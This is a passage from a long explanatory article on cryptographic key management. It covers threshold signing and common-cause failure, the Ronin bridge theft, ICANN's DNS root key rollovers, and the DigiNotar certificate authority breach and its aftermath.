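All the figures in those tables are calculated as if each holder's absence or corruption were independent of the others'. Suppose we add a 5 per cent chance that one event keeps all seven holders away at once. The 3-of-7 rule then fails 5.02 per cent of the time instead of 0.02, and the 5-of-7 rule 7.4 per cent instead of 2.6. Even a rule that let any one of the seven sign alone would fail 5 per cent of the time. Recruiting 500 holders would not help if the same event kept them all away. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The only ways to reduce that 5 per cent are to make the event less likely or to find holders it would not affect.

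Corruption can also have a shared cause, such as a court order or a hidden flaw in a device that all the holders use. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one such event compromises every holder, the risk under the 5-of-7 rule rises nearly 50,000-fold, from 2 in a billion to about 1 in 10,000. Raising the quorum from five to seven would leave the risk almost unchanged.

ICANN faced a common cause of failure in 2020, when the pandemic stopped its volunteers from travelling. Davies described another, which he called "fate sharing", in the recovery system. The encrypted backups of the KSK are in the same buildings as the HSMs they are meant to replace. Few disasters would ruin every HSM and spare the backups, so he wondered whether the recovery shares were useful at all. He suggested keeping the backups elsewhere or opening a third site, but noted that a third site would give attackers another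 place to break into.

### The Ronin theft

In March 2022, thieves stole about $622 million (Fortune, 2022) from Ronin, a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network through a "bridge", a program that held the deposits and released them when at least five of nine computers, called validators, had signed. The program counted the separate signatures itself, and no person checked a payment before it went out.

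According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the operator's post-mortem, the theft took place in five steps:

1. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and so was one signature short of a quorum.
2. In November 2021, to cope with heavy traffic, it asked the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, for permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf.
3. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody withdrew the permission.
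4. Attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee through targeted phishing and used that access to reach the company's four validators.
5. On 23 March they used the old permission to get the Axie DAO's signature as well, then withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions.

The post-mortem counts the Axie DAO's key among five that the attackers controlled, but it also describes them as needing only a signature, which the leftover permission gave them. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

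If the nine validators had been independent, each with a 1 per cent chance of compromise, the chance of losing five would have been about 1 in 80 million. But anyone who got far enough into Sky Mavis's systems could obtain five signatures without compromising anyone else. The bridge followed its 5-of-9 rule and paid out because the five signatures were valid.

The theft went unnoticed for six days because a quorum triggers no alarm when the wrong people meet it, and Sky Mavis had no system to monitor large withdrawals. The company investigated on 29 March only because a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

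Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the operator's first notice, says Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators had fallen behind the rest of the network or got stuck. This is Crocker's absence problem, but with computers instead of volunteers. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight. If each validator were independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time, a 5-of-9 rule would block withdrawals about 0.09 per cent of the time, and an 8-of-9 rule about 23 per cent. The higher threshold did not disrupt withdrawals at first because Ronin had already shut the bridge.

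Two days after the discovery, Ronin blamed the small number of validators for the attack. It planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators would help if different organisations ran them and protected them separately. If Sky Mavis had run 56 of 100 validators and the threshold had stayed at five-ninths, phishing the same employee would still have been enough. A designer needs to count how many separate break-ins a thief would need. That number can fall without anyone changing the threshold, as happened when the Axie DAO granted its temporary permission.

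### Dividing the DNS root key among organisations

Before the DNS root was signed, the US government considered splitting the KSK among independent organisations. In October 2008, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for comments on DNSSEC and attached several diagrams of who might do what (NTIA, *Public Comments Regarding the Deployment of DNSSEC*, 2008). *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, titled "M of N", divided the KSK among two or more "root key operators", a set number of whom would have to combine their shares to rebuild the key. Lamb (2008), in slides for network operators, identifies flows 4 and 5 as the ICANN and VeriSign proposals, so this one came from neither.

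VeriSign had also proposed splitting control, but its holders would unlock hardware instead of rebuilding a key. The holders would be the twelve organisations that serve the root zone to the public. The company argued that a single organisation in charge of the KSK would be open to "failure or capture", and that holders should be neutral, competent, trustworthy and acceptable to most of the internet community. The twelve already had a long record of running the root together, and they included companies, universities and non-profits.

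They did not have secure buildings for the HSMs, however, and VeriSign offered to provide these under contract. It said this would give it no special control over the KSK. That is true as long as the HSM resists tampering, but VeriSign would have had the device in its own building. Under the same proposal it would also have held the ZSK, and ICANN's rules now require separate holders for the two keys.

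The system that began operating in 2010 left the KSK with ICANN and gave credentials to individual volunteers. The volunteers had less power than organisations with their own lawyers and staff, but ICANN could choose them from many countries. Nine of VeriSign's twelve organisations were based in the United States, so American courts would have had jurisdiction over enough of them to form any quorum of up to nine.

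## How is a root key replaced while everyone still depends on it?

Sharing a root key among many holders protects it against theft and loss, but the key still has to be replaced eventually. A better signature method may become available, and an organisation that has never changed its key will be out of practice when it has to. A planned replacement is called a rollover. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* sets out a plan to replace the KSK every three years, partly to keep procedures and software ready for the change. ICANN has switched to a new KSK twice, in October 2018 and October 2026.

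No higher key can certify a new KSK, so ICANN has to sign it with the outgoing KSK, the only key that every DNS verifier already accepts.

Most of these verifiers are resolvers, servers that look up names on behalf of users. A large internet provider's resolvers may serve millions of people. Verisign's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2025) lists three ways for a resolver to get a new trust anchor. An administrator can enter it by hand, the operating system vendor can ship it in an update, or the resolver can get it from the DNS itself through the procedure in RFC 5011. Verisign expects most resolvers to use RFC 5011.

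### The old key introduces the new one

RFC 5011 dates from 2007 and works as follows:

1. ICANN adds the new public key to the root's list of keys. Only the old KSK signs the list.
2. A resolver fetches the list and finds an unfamiliar key, vouched for by a key it already accepts. It stores the new key as a candidate and starts a 30-day timer.
3. If the new key stays on the list, correctly signed, for the whole 30 days, the resolver adds it to its permanent trust anchors. It now has two.
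4. On the day of the switch, the new key starts signing the list and the old key stops. The old key stays on the list, and resolvers still accept it.
5. Some months later, ICANN marks the old key as revoked and signs the list with both keys. The old key therefore signs its own revocation, which shows resolvers that the notice came from someone who has that key.
6. A resolver that sees the mark stops accepting the old key at once and deletes it 30 days later. ICANN then removes the key from the list.

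The 30-day wait is needed because otherwise a thief with a copy of the old key could introduce a key of their own, and resolvers would accept it immediately.

| Step | KSK-2017 | KSK-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PTI generates the key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
| Key appears in the root zone | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers can begin to accept it | 10 August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
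| Key takes over signing | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| ICANN revokes the previous key | 11 January 2019 | due 11 January 2027 |
| Previous key leaves the root zone | 22 March 2019 | due 22 March 2027 |

Resolvers switch to the new key list at different times because each may keep its old copy for up to 48 hours. Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, measured the 2018 switch from about 18,000 vantage points and found that half had the new list after 16 hours and 99.5 per cent had it after 48. If resolvers had fetched their copies at evenly spread times, half would have had the new list after 24 hours, but many discard their copies early.

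Some operators used the delay deliberately. A large European internet provider told Müller and colleagues that it had fetched a fresh copy of the old list just before the switch, so it could keep using that copy for nearly two days and see whether anyone else had trouble.

### Why ICANN postponed the first rollover

When engineers first signed the root in 2010, they expected to replace the key after about five years. Planning began in 2013, paused when the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of IANA, and resumed in 2015. The planners worried most that some resolvers would miss the new key. Those resolvers would reject every signed answer, leaving their users unable to reach websites by name. This could affect up to 13 per cent of internet users. The planners also worried that the longer key list might be sent in pieces, which firewalls sometimes block.

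ICANN scheduled the switch for 11 October 2017 but had no direct way to find out which resolvers had accepted KSK-2017. Wessels had started work in late 2015 on a method for resolvers to report their own trust anchors, which he describes in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017). A resolver periodically sends the root servers a query whose name contains a short code for each key it accepts. For example, a query for "_ta-4a5c" means that the resolver accepts only KSK-2010. The standard, RFC 8145, came out in April 2017, which Wessels thought was probably too late to affect that year's rollover.

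By September 2017, Verisign's two root servers were receiving these signals from about 1,300 addresses a day. Most began to report KSK-2017 in August, as soon as the 30 days were up, but about 8 per cent (only about a hundred addresses a day in Verisign's data) did not, and that share stopped falling. Nobody knew who operated these addresses or how many people depended on them. On 27 September, two weeks before the switch was due, ICANN postponed it. Its *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* attributes the delay to "confusing signals".

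The signals then got worse. In ICANN's data from February and March 2018, about 509,000 of 1.2 million addresses, or 42 per cent, reported only the old key. Most of those sent only one signal each, though a server should report regularly. Müller and colleagues looked at what else such addresses had asked one of the root servers. Apart from the root itself, the names they queried most often belonged to a provider of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another company's servers. The provider's Android app contained a DNS verifier and a file that included KSK-2010 but not KSK-2017.

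They contacted the provider in April 2018, and after it updated its software, the share of signals reporting only the old key fell back to about 8 per cent. ICANN then went ahead with the switch, although it had stopped a year earlier because of the same 8 per cent figure. By then researchers had studied where the signals came from and estimated that the switch would harm few users.

The episode shows that counting addresses is a poor way to estimate how many people are affected. A phone that connects for an hour and a resolver serving a million households each count as one address. Several machines can also share an address and report different keys, and some signals named keys that ICANN had never used in the root. Müller and colleagues add that an attacker could forge signals to make it look as if resolvers lacked the new key, although they found no evidence that anyone had. Someone who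 wanted to keep an old key in use could try to delay its replacement by forging such signals.

### What broke in 2018

The switch took place at 16:00 UTC on 11 October 2018. According to an ICANN presentation (2018), after 72 hours the organisation had received no direct reports of trouble and had seen fewer than ten on social media, mailing lists and forums. It was looking into outages at two internet providers, Eir in Ireland and Consolidated Communications in Vermont.

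Müller and colleagues compared resolvers before and after the switch using RIPE Atlas, a network of small volunteer-hosted devices that researchers use to run tests. These devices relied on 35,719 resolver addresses. Of the resolvers that had always validated correctly before the switch, 970 began rejecting valid signatures in the following days and 747 stopped checking signatures. Resolvers fail for other reasons too, so the researchers looked for those that had also begun requesting the root's keys at least 1.5 times as often as before, and found 359. Of these, 218 recovered within an hour and 138 took longer, typically more than 39 hours. The other three had not recovered when the measurements ended.

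The effect on users was smaller, because nearly half of the test devices that relied on a failing resolver had another to fall back on. The other 175, about 1 per cent of the vantage points, had only failing resolvers, and more than 70 per cent of them had trouble for an hour or less. The rollover probably caused the Irish outage, since Eir's resolvers sent a burst of key requests that peaked a day after the switch and died down after three days.

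ICANN's *Review of the 2018 DNSSEC KSK Rollover* (2019) called the rollover "an overwhelming success" with no significant outages. Müller and colleagues quote that verdict and agree with it as far as users are concerned. But they list more problems than the review does, and the one they consider biggest is one the planners had not foreseen.

### The flood after the revocation

Before the switch, Verisign's two root servers received about 15 million requests a day for the root's list of keys. Afterwards they received 75 million a day, as expected, because a resolver that cannot validate the list often asks for it again. ICANN revoked KSK-2010 on 11 January 2019, and within 24 hours daily requests passed 200 million. By March they exceeded one billion, or 7 per cent of all traffic to those two servers. On 22 March, ICANN removed the revoked key from the list, and the requests immediately fell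 sharply.

To find the cause, Müller and colleagues contacted the operators of the busiest sources. At a university in the American Midwest, students' virtual machines were still running after a class exercise on the DNS, and the excess requests stopped when staff shut the machines down. The researchers copied the exercise's settings into a test resolver that ran BIND, a widely used DNS program. They gave it only the old key. In 20 trials it sometimes behaved normally and sometimes sent a burst of key requests for every question it received. They concluded that BIND probably had two bugs, one triggered by a missing new key and one by the revoked key. BIND's developers had not confirmed this by September 2019.

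This happened without anyone having to break anything. Each resolver was retrying a failed check, and its users may not have noticed if a second resolver was answering for them. The root servers kept working, but their operators bore the burden of faulty resolvers that they could not repair and whose owners, in most cases, they could not identify.

After the revocation, resolvers started to delete the old key, KSK-2010, but by the end of July 2019 almost 39 per cent of signalling addresses reported it again. One cause was that the current long-term version of Ubuntu, a popular operating system, shipped with both keys. To delete the old key, a machine had to run for 30 days while the revocation was published. ICANN stopped publishing it on 22 March, so any machine installed after 20 February kept KSK-2010. BIND also kept the key on disk, and the researchers expected BIND to accept it again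 if it reappeared in the root zone. This was harmless because PTI destroyed its last copy of the private key in August 2019, but a stolen copy could still have been used against those machines.

### The second rollover

ICANN had intended to change the key again after three years, but the pandemic kept its volunteers from travelling, and normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022. The next attempt produced KSK-2023, which PTI abandoned because its HSMs were ageing. PTI had already copied the key to the second site in July 2023, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Dropping it delayed the change by about a year but harmed nobody, because it had not yet appeared in the root zone. If resolvers had already accepted the key, ICANN would also have had to revoke it.

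The 2017 plan allowed three months between the new key's publication and its first use, which the postponement stretched to 15. Müller and colleagues noted that this had accidentally tested a standby key, a successor published in the root zone long before it is needed, and they recommended the practice for the future. ICANN allowed 21 months for KSK-2024 and now plans on about two years. IANA points out that a long standby period would also let it switch early in an emergency, since most resolvers would already accept the next key.

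By early March 2025, 91.3 per cent of signalling resolvers reported KSK-2024, and by July 2026 more than 95 per cent did. In *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, Wessels and Arends (2026) compared the KSK-2017 and KSK-2024 rollovers from the day each new key appeared in the zone. The adoption curves were nearly identical, except for a temporary dip in the KSK-2017 curve.

The remaining few per cent could have been phones or whole countries' providers, so ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) told administrators to check the key file by hand instead of assuming that the automatic update had worked. It warned that a network whose validating resolver lacked the key would suffer "total DNS resolution failures". The automatic update can fail without warning. In 2018, the few failures that Müller and colleagues traced to RFC 5011, the automatic update protocol, came from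 resolvers that had no permission to save the new key to disk, or that ran on temporary virtual machines and lost the key whenever the machines were rebuilt.

The switch took place on schedule on 11 October 2026. ICANN announced four days later that it was complete, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had also received reports of problems on some systems and was still assessing whether the switch had caused them.

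Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, estimated that about 60 million users relied on resolvers that reported they did not trust KSK-2024. Those users should have lost access to the DNS unless they had another resolver. The share of users whose resolvers validate signatures stayed at about 39 to 40 per cent, which makes a mass failure very unlikely. But the share is too coarse to show what happened to the 60 million. If the internet has roughly six billion users, they are 1 per cent of the total, and losing all of them would have moved the share by at most one percentage point, about the width of the range.

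### What the key's owner cannot see

Huston's estimate comes from the Root Key Sentinel, a different kind of test from the signals that confused ICANN in 2017. He describes it in APNIC's *Measuring the KSK Roll* (2018). A user's device asks its resolver for a special name that refers to a particular key. A resolver that supports the test answers normally if it accepts that key and returns an error if it does not. Because the queries come from users' devices, a researcher can estimate how many people each answer represents.

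Two weeks before the 2018 switch, signals to the root servers suggested that about 8 per cent of resolvers lacked the new key. Among users whose resolvers supported the Sentinel test, 99.93 per cent had a validating resolver with the new key, which leaves 0.07 per cent. But few resolvers supported the test. As late as spring 2019, Müller and colleagues found that about 98 per cent of the 21,563 resolvers they tested did not. Huston also notes that many users have several resolvers, and their devices try the next if one is slow to answer, so users may keep service even if one of their resolvers has a bad result. In APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), he found that the signals to the root servers and the RIPE Atlas tests pointed to "very different outcomes".

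Better measurement would help, but only the switch itself can conclusively test whether resolvers have accepted the new key. Until then, the old key still signs the list, so a resolver that missed the new key works normally. Its users are cut off when the old key stops signing. ICANN can limit the damage by leaving the old key valid for three months after the switch. It prepares signatures in advance both for continuing with the new key and for going back to the old one. If too many resolvers failed, it could switch back at any time before it revokes the old key.

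ICANN owns the key, but the lists of accepted keys are on other people's machines. Ana has only one controller, so she can test it directly. She can sign a harmless order with her new key and check that the gate moves, then sign one with her old key and check that it does not. She would need both tests because a controller that accepts the new key may still accept the old one, as the Ubuntu machines did. ICANN cannot run these tests on millions of resolvers. It could ask them to report more about themselves, and Müller and colleagues suggested that signals should identify their true source and the number of users behind it, but they acknowledged serious concerns about collecting such detail.

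### Changing the signature method

ICANN plans to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March. Under IANA's schedule, PTI will delete the private key on 29 April and generate KSK-2027 the next day.

The rollover after that will be harder, because ICANN wants to change the signature method as well as the key. All three KSKs that have signed the root used RSA. The new one would use ECDSA, which produces much shorter signatures. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), its report on a public consultation, says RSA is still secure but ECDSA is now the recommended choice and more widely used. The change would not protect the root against a large quantum computer, which would break both methods.

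For about two years, the root zone would contain both an RSA key and an ECDSA key. The DNSSEC standards require a zone that lists keys for two algorithms to sign its records with both, so Verisign would have to add ECDSA signatures to the RSA ones, making responses longer. ICANN wants to keep nearly all responses under 1,232 bytes, because longer ones may force resolvers to repeat the query over a slower type of connection. To save space, it proposes shortening Verisign's RSA zone signing key from 2,048 bits to 1,536.

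Shortening the zone signing key to 1,536 bits drew more comment than any other part of the plan. Critics said that NIST does not recognise this size and that the change would cut the key's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96 for about three years. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so losing 16 to 22 bits makes the key between 65,000 and four million times easier to break. ICANN agrees that the key would be weaker but says attackers still could not break it in the roughly 110 days that each zone signing key is exposed. Its security advisory committee, SSAC, accepts that argument but asked for an independent estimate of what such an attack would cost.

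Several people proposed that Verisign move its zone signing key to ECDSA first, so that the RSA key would not need to shrink. ICANN replied that a zone with an ECDSA zone signing key and no matching KSK would violate the standards. It said modern resolvers would probably handle this, but the root also has to work for old and badly maintained ones. ICANN therefore accepted a smaller RSA key, because it could calculate how much weaker that key would be but could not calculate the compatibility risk.

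The objectors included Michael St Johns, who wrote RFC 5011. He argued that ICANN's plan to publish the old key's revocation for 70 days was too short, because some resolvers might still be using a stored copy of the earlier list. He wanted the period doubled or tripled. Others wanted ICANN to keep publishing the revocation until the signals showed that few resolvers still relied on the old key. ICANN answered that a resolver acts on a revocation as soon as it sees one, and that stored copies last for days, not weeks. It refused to base the timing on the signals because in 2018 they had seemed to settle and then query traffic had risen again.

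ICANN's answer is convincing for resolvers that are running when the notice appears. It does not cover machines installed later from an old copy of the software, which is how KSK-2010 came back. About 3.5 per cent of signalling resolvers still had that key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. Müller and colleagues recommended leaving a revocation in place until it is reasonably certain that systems have dropped the key. They were mainly concerned with compromised keys, and 70 days is easier to defend for a routine retirement, where PTI destroys the private key.

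SSAC also pointed out that the plan lets ICANN extend a phase but gives no criteria for doing so. ICANN conceded this and promised to publish criteria, along with software that lets developers rehearse each phase. The consultation drew 12 submissions, and ICANN made no structural changes after it. ICANN noted a lack of responses from the people who write and run resolvers, and said it would approach them directly. It intends to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

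## What happened when the certificate authority DigiNotar was broken into?

ICANN has only ever replaced its root key on its own timetable, but DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had to deal with a break-in. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and used its keys to sign hundreds of false certificates, and by late September the company was bankrupt. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, by the firm's chief executive, Prins (2011), gave interim findings after less than a week's work. A year later, *Black Tulip*, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), gave the full account, for which they had copied the disks of 265 systems.

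### What DigiNotar did

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for signing documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature, and for Dutch government services. The government certificates, known as PKIoverheid, supported services such as citizens' logins and vehicle and property registration.

Every browser comes with a list of certificate authorities whose root keys it accepts, and DigiNotar was on most of these lists. A browser will normally accept a certificate for any website from any authority on its list. The security of Google's users therefore depended on DigiNotar, whether or not Google did business with it, and on every other listed company. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, put the number of certificate companies worldwide in the hundreds.

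The government certificates had a different trust anchor, the Dutch state's own root key. The state had used it to certify one of DigiNotar's keys, much as Ana certified Ben's. Most of the website certificates led back to DigiNotar's own root key, which no higher key could cancel.

### How the intruder reached the signing servers

| Date (2011) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder takes over two public web servers |
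| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network segment that contains the signing servers |
| 2 July | First attempts to get a false certificate signed |
| 10 July | First success, followed by 282 more false certificates the same day |
| 18 July | 124 more |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates |
| 20 July | A last burst of 124 |
| 24 July | Last trace of the intruder |
| 4 August | Mass interception of Google users in Iran begins |
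| 28 August | An Iranian user posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust and takes over operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The two web servers ran outdated software with known security holes. From them the intruder got into a database server in the office network, and then into the segment where eight servers managed DigiNotar's dozens of certificate authorities, each with its own key and purpose. The signing servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder built tunnels through machines they already controlled, using the port that normally carries encrypted web traffic. The tunnels gave the intruder a remote desktop on the servers, which let them operate the signing software remotely.

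The servers were in a room that staff could enter only with electronic cards, a hand scan and a PIN, through doors that opened one at a time. These barriers could not stop an attack over the network. Prins found strong indications that the signing servers could be reached from the company's management network. All of them belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of machines with shared accounts, so one administrator's username and password gave access to every server. The password was weak enough for a program to guess.

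Even so, the intruder needed eight days of experiments to produce a certificate. On 10 July they got 85 from one server and, in four hours, 198 from another. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 531 in all. Of these, 26 covered every Google address, and others carried the names of Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the CIA, MI6 and Mossad. Another 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", but none of the 333 certificates that Fox-IT recovered could certify further keys. A certificate with that power would have let the intruder keep producing false ones without access to DigiNotar's servers.

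The intruder left a Persian phrase in a script, supposedly meaning "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same phrase had appeared after a break-in at another certificate company, Comodo, in March 2011. Someone calling himself ComodoHacker claimed both attacks, and SecurityWeek quotes him saying he attacked DigiNotar in revenge for Dutch soldiers' failure to prevent the massacre of 8,000 Muslims 16 years earlier. SecurityWeek treats the shared phrase as confirmation, though a phrase is easy to copy. A footnote by Hoogstraaten and colleagues has better evidence. The claimant published a program signed with the false Google certificate's key, which only the intruder, or someone the intruder had given the key to, could have done. Internet addresses that the intruder exposed by mistake pointed to Iran. None of this establishes who carried out the interception that followed.

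### Discovery, silence and a warning from Iran

DigiNotar automatically compared the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records. This check had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it flagged certificates that nobody had ordered. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. It hired an outside security firm, which reported that the intruder had broken into at least one web server and one signing server. On 28 July staff also found that someone at an Iranian address had been checking one of the false certificates. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem.

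DigiNotar did not tell the government or its customers about the break-in. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, puts this failure first among the issues it raises. The Dutch government's computer emergency team heard of the false Google certificate from its German counterpart and contacted DigiNotar on 29 August, 41 days after the company discovered the break-in. The mass interception had begun 16 days after that discovery, so a public warning in July could have prompted browser makers to act before most of the harm was done.

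The interception probably worked as follows:

1. The attacker flooded DNS servers with forged answers, so that people who typed in a Google address reached the attacker's machine. (DNSSEC can detect this, but only for names whose owners sign them.)
2. The attacker's machine presented the false Google certificate.
3. The browser followed the chain of signatures back to DigiNotar, found DigiNotar on its list, and showed the page as secure.
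4. The attacker could then read the traffic or collect the user's password.

A stolen Gmail login would also have let the attacker reset the victim's passwords on Facebook and Twitter. Prins advised every Google user in Iran to at least log out and back in, and preferably to change their password.

On 28 August a customer of the Iranian provider ParsOnline asked on a Google support forum about a warning in his browser, Google Chrome. Besides the usual list of authorities, Chrome contains a record of which certificates to expect from Google's own sites, and the certificate he received did not match it. Browsers without such a record would have accepted the certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that the attack came to light only because Chrome users reported the warnings.

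Fox-IT estimated the number of victims from the logs of DigiNotar's status server. When a browser receives a certificate, it can send the serial number to the issuing authority to check that the certificate is still valid. The server had confirmed the false Google certificate as valid 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95 per cent of the requests came from Iran, and most of the rest seem to have come from VPNs and similar services that hide a user's location.

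The figure of roughly 300,000 victims is therefore a count of addresses, which are as rough a guide to the number of people here as they were in ICANN's first rollover. The count also misses users of some older browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, which never sent requests to the server. The logs are more reliable on timing. They show that the mass requests for the Google certificate lasted 25 days, whereas ENISA wrote of almost two months of eavesdropping. Browsers also sent between one and 231 requests about each of eight other serial numbers that DigiNotar could not identify. These requests may be traces of smaller interceptions or of the attacker's tests.

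The intruder's last trace in the network dates from 24 July, so the mass interception happened after the break-in was over. The Google certificate, signed on 10 July, was valid for two years and could be used without further access to DigiNotar's servers.

### Signatures without a stolen key

DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs, and Fox-IT did not find that anyone had copied a key. The intruder didn't need to copy one, because the HSMs signed whatever the signing servers sent them, and the intruder controlled those servers.

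The intruder still needed an active key in the HSM, and a key became active only after an employee inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN. If staff had activated a key for each job and then removed the card, the intruder would have had to wait for someone to activate one again. But in DigiNotar's normal routine, two employees approved a customer's request, a third processed it, and the software then automatically sent it to be signed. Nobody went to the HSM during this process, so a key had to be active already.

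Many of the keys seem to have been active all the time. Fox-IT worked this out from the revocation lists, which an authority issues regularly to name the certificates it has cancelled. An authority has to sign each list, and the logs showed that software was doing this unattended for 35 of DigiNotar's authorities, not counting the test ones. DigiNotar's own root key was among those in use, so unlike ICANN's, it was ready to sign at any time, on a network that an outsider had entered.

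Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that a key is usable only while its smartcard is in the HSM. Together with the evidence that keys were always active, this implies that staff left cards in the device. They do not say this explicitly, and they list exactly how the keys were activated as an open question. DigiNotar could not produce a record of who had inserted or removed which card, or when.

The only authority that Fox-IT could clear was CCV, which served electronic payments in shops. The intruder had broken into CCV's server and installed password-cracking tools there, but could not use the key without its card. The company reported that the card had stayed in a vault throughout.

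### Why DigiNotar could not revoke what it had signed

Revoking a certificate requires its serial number, and after the break-in nobody had a full list of serial numbers. The signing software kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Someone had deleted database records, and two log files failed their integrity checks. On the server that issued government certificates, logging stopped for eight hours on the night of 2 July. The HSM kept its own short log but lost it whenever the device was switched off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store a copy elsewhere.

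DigiNotar's surviving records could not be fully matched to each other. The signing logs recorded the name on each certificate but no serial number, and a separate database held serial numbers but no names. Fox-IT found 198 false certificates in the logs that it could not match to any stored certificate, and 236 serial numbers that it could not match to anything. Some of those serial numbers may have come from software errors, and some probably belonged to the 198 missing certificates, but there was no way to pair them. The intruder might also have deleted other entries.

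DigiNotar's clean-up in July therefore missed many certificates. It revoked 332, the same number that Fox-IT later found in the databases with their serial numbers. The other 199 had left only a line in a log. Of these, 184 came from the authority Public CA 2025, and only one of those 184 has ever been found, the Google certificate that the Iranian user's warning exposed. Even then DigiNotar had no record of it, so to cancel it staff had to create a new certificate with the same serial number and revoke that.

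The status server made the problem worse. Prins explains that under the standard of the time, a server would normally answer "good" for any serial number that was not on its list of revoked certificates, even if it had no record of that number. DigiNotar could not make its list complete, so its server could approve fraudulent certificates.

On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule. Its server now answered "revoked" for any serial number that did not appear in the back-office records. This cancelled all the fraudulent certificates missing from those records at once, without anyone having to identify them, at least for browsers that asked the server and received its reply.

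No change to the server could stop it from approving a forged certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one, because browsers sent it only the serial number. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought that the signing software might be able to produce such a forgery, with the same dates as the original and only the key changed. DigiNotar itself had just used a duplicate serial number to cancel the Google certificate. The back-office records were also on the office network, which the intruder had entered. Even certificates that seemed to predate the break-in were no longer reliable, because the intruder could have backdated them.

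Fox-IT concluded that every certificate from the compromised servers had to be revoked, and that software makers had to remove all of DigiNotar's authorities except CCV from their lists of trusted authorities. The databases contained about 124,000 certificates, some of them expired. Only 531 were known to be false, but nobody could prove that the others were genuine.

### Removal, takeover and bankruptcy

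Browser makers responded in stages. On 29 August, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla published notices about the false Google certificate. Two days later Chrome began to block a list of serial numbers known to be false, which had the same weakness as DigiNotar's own revocations. On 2 September Fox-IT found that the intruder had broken into the server for government certificates. The next day the government announced that it no longer trusted DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not yet dropped the company did so. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* instead attributes the decision of Google, Microsoft and Mozilla to drop the whole company to the news on 4 September that there were more than 500 false certificates, including ones for intelligence services.

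Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar without its consent, because the trust list is part of their software, which they can update. This made up for the lack of a higher key that could revoke DigiNotar's. It also hurt everyone who had bought a genuine certificate, since a browser could not tell a notary's website from a forger's.

The Dutch government was the most exposed of these customers, and it asked for a delay before the removal took full effect, probably because it needed time to replace its own certificates. Bits of Freedom reports that the government had decided to buy certificates from other authorities because it could not rule out forgeries. But according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review of the government's conduct, it had no overview of how many DigiNotar certificates were in use or what they were for. DigiNotar revoked the government certificates only on 28 September,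 25 days after the government had stopped trusting them. Most of the rest followed on 1 November. The tax administration still kept using some after adding other safeguards and accepting what Hoogstraaten and colleagues call minimal risks.

On 3 September DigiNotar's board gave power of attorney to an operational director who acted for the state. This put the government in control of the company, which it had just told the public not to trust, and let it keep services going while it replaced the certificates. The government also took charge of Fox-IT's investigation.

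The telecoms regulator had meanwhile begun its own inquiry. On 31 August it demanded DigiNotar's latest audit report, by PricewaterhouseCoopers, and a draft of Fox-IT's findings, according to ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*. On 14 September it ended DigiNotar's registration as a supplier of legally binding signatures. The company's American parent, VASCO, had said the breach would have little effect on DigiNotar's business. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day.

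### What the investigators recommended

Hoogstraaten and colleagues think ordinary users can do very little against such an attack, so the security of every certificate authority matters to everyone. They recommend keeping critical systems off internet-connected networks as far as possible, and storing logs on a separate machine behind a one-way gateway so that an intruder cannot edit them. They also suggest using the status server as an alarm, because a query about a serial number that the authority never issued is a sign of forgery. Much of their other advice is standard practice, such as installing updates, hiring testers to attack the system, and having different people run the servers and the firewall. They add that not every recommendation implies a failing at DigiNotar.

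DigiNotar's status logs contained that warning sign. Browsers began querying unknown serial numbers on 10 July, and from 4 August they sent thousands of queries about the Google certificate. Nobody at the company appears to have been looking for such queries.

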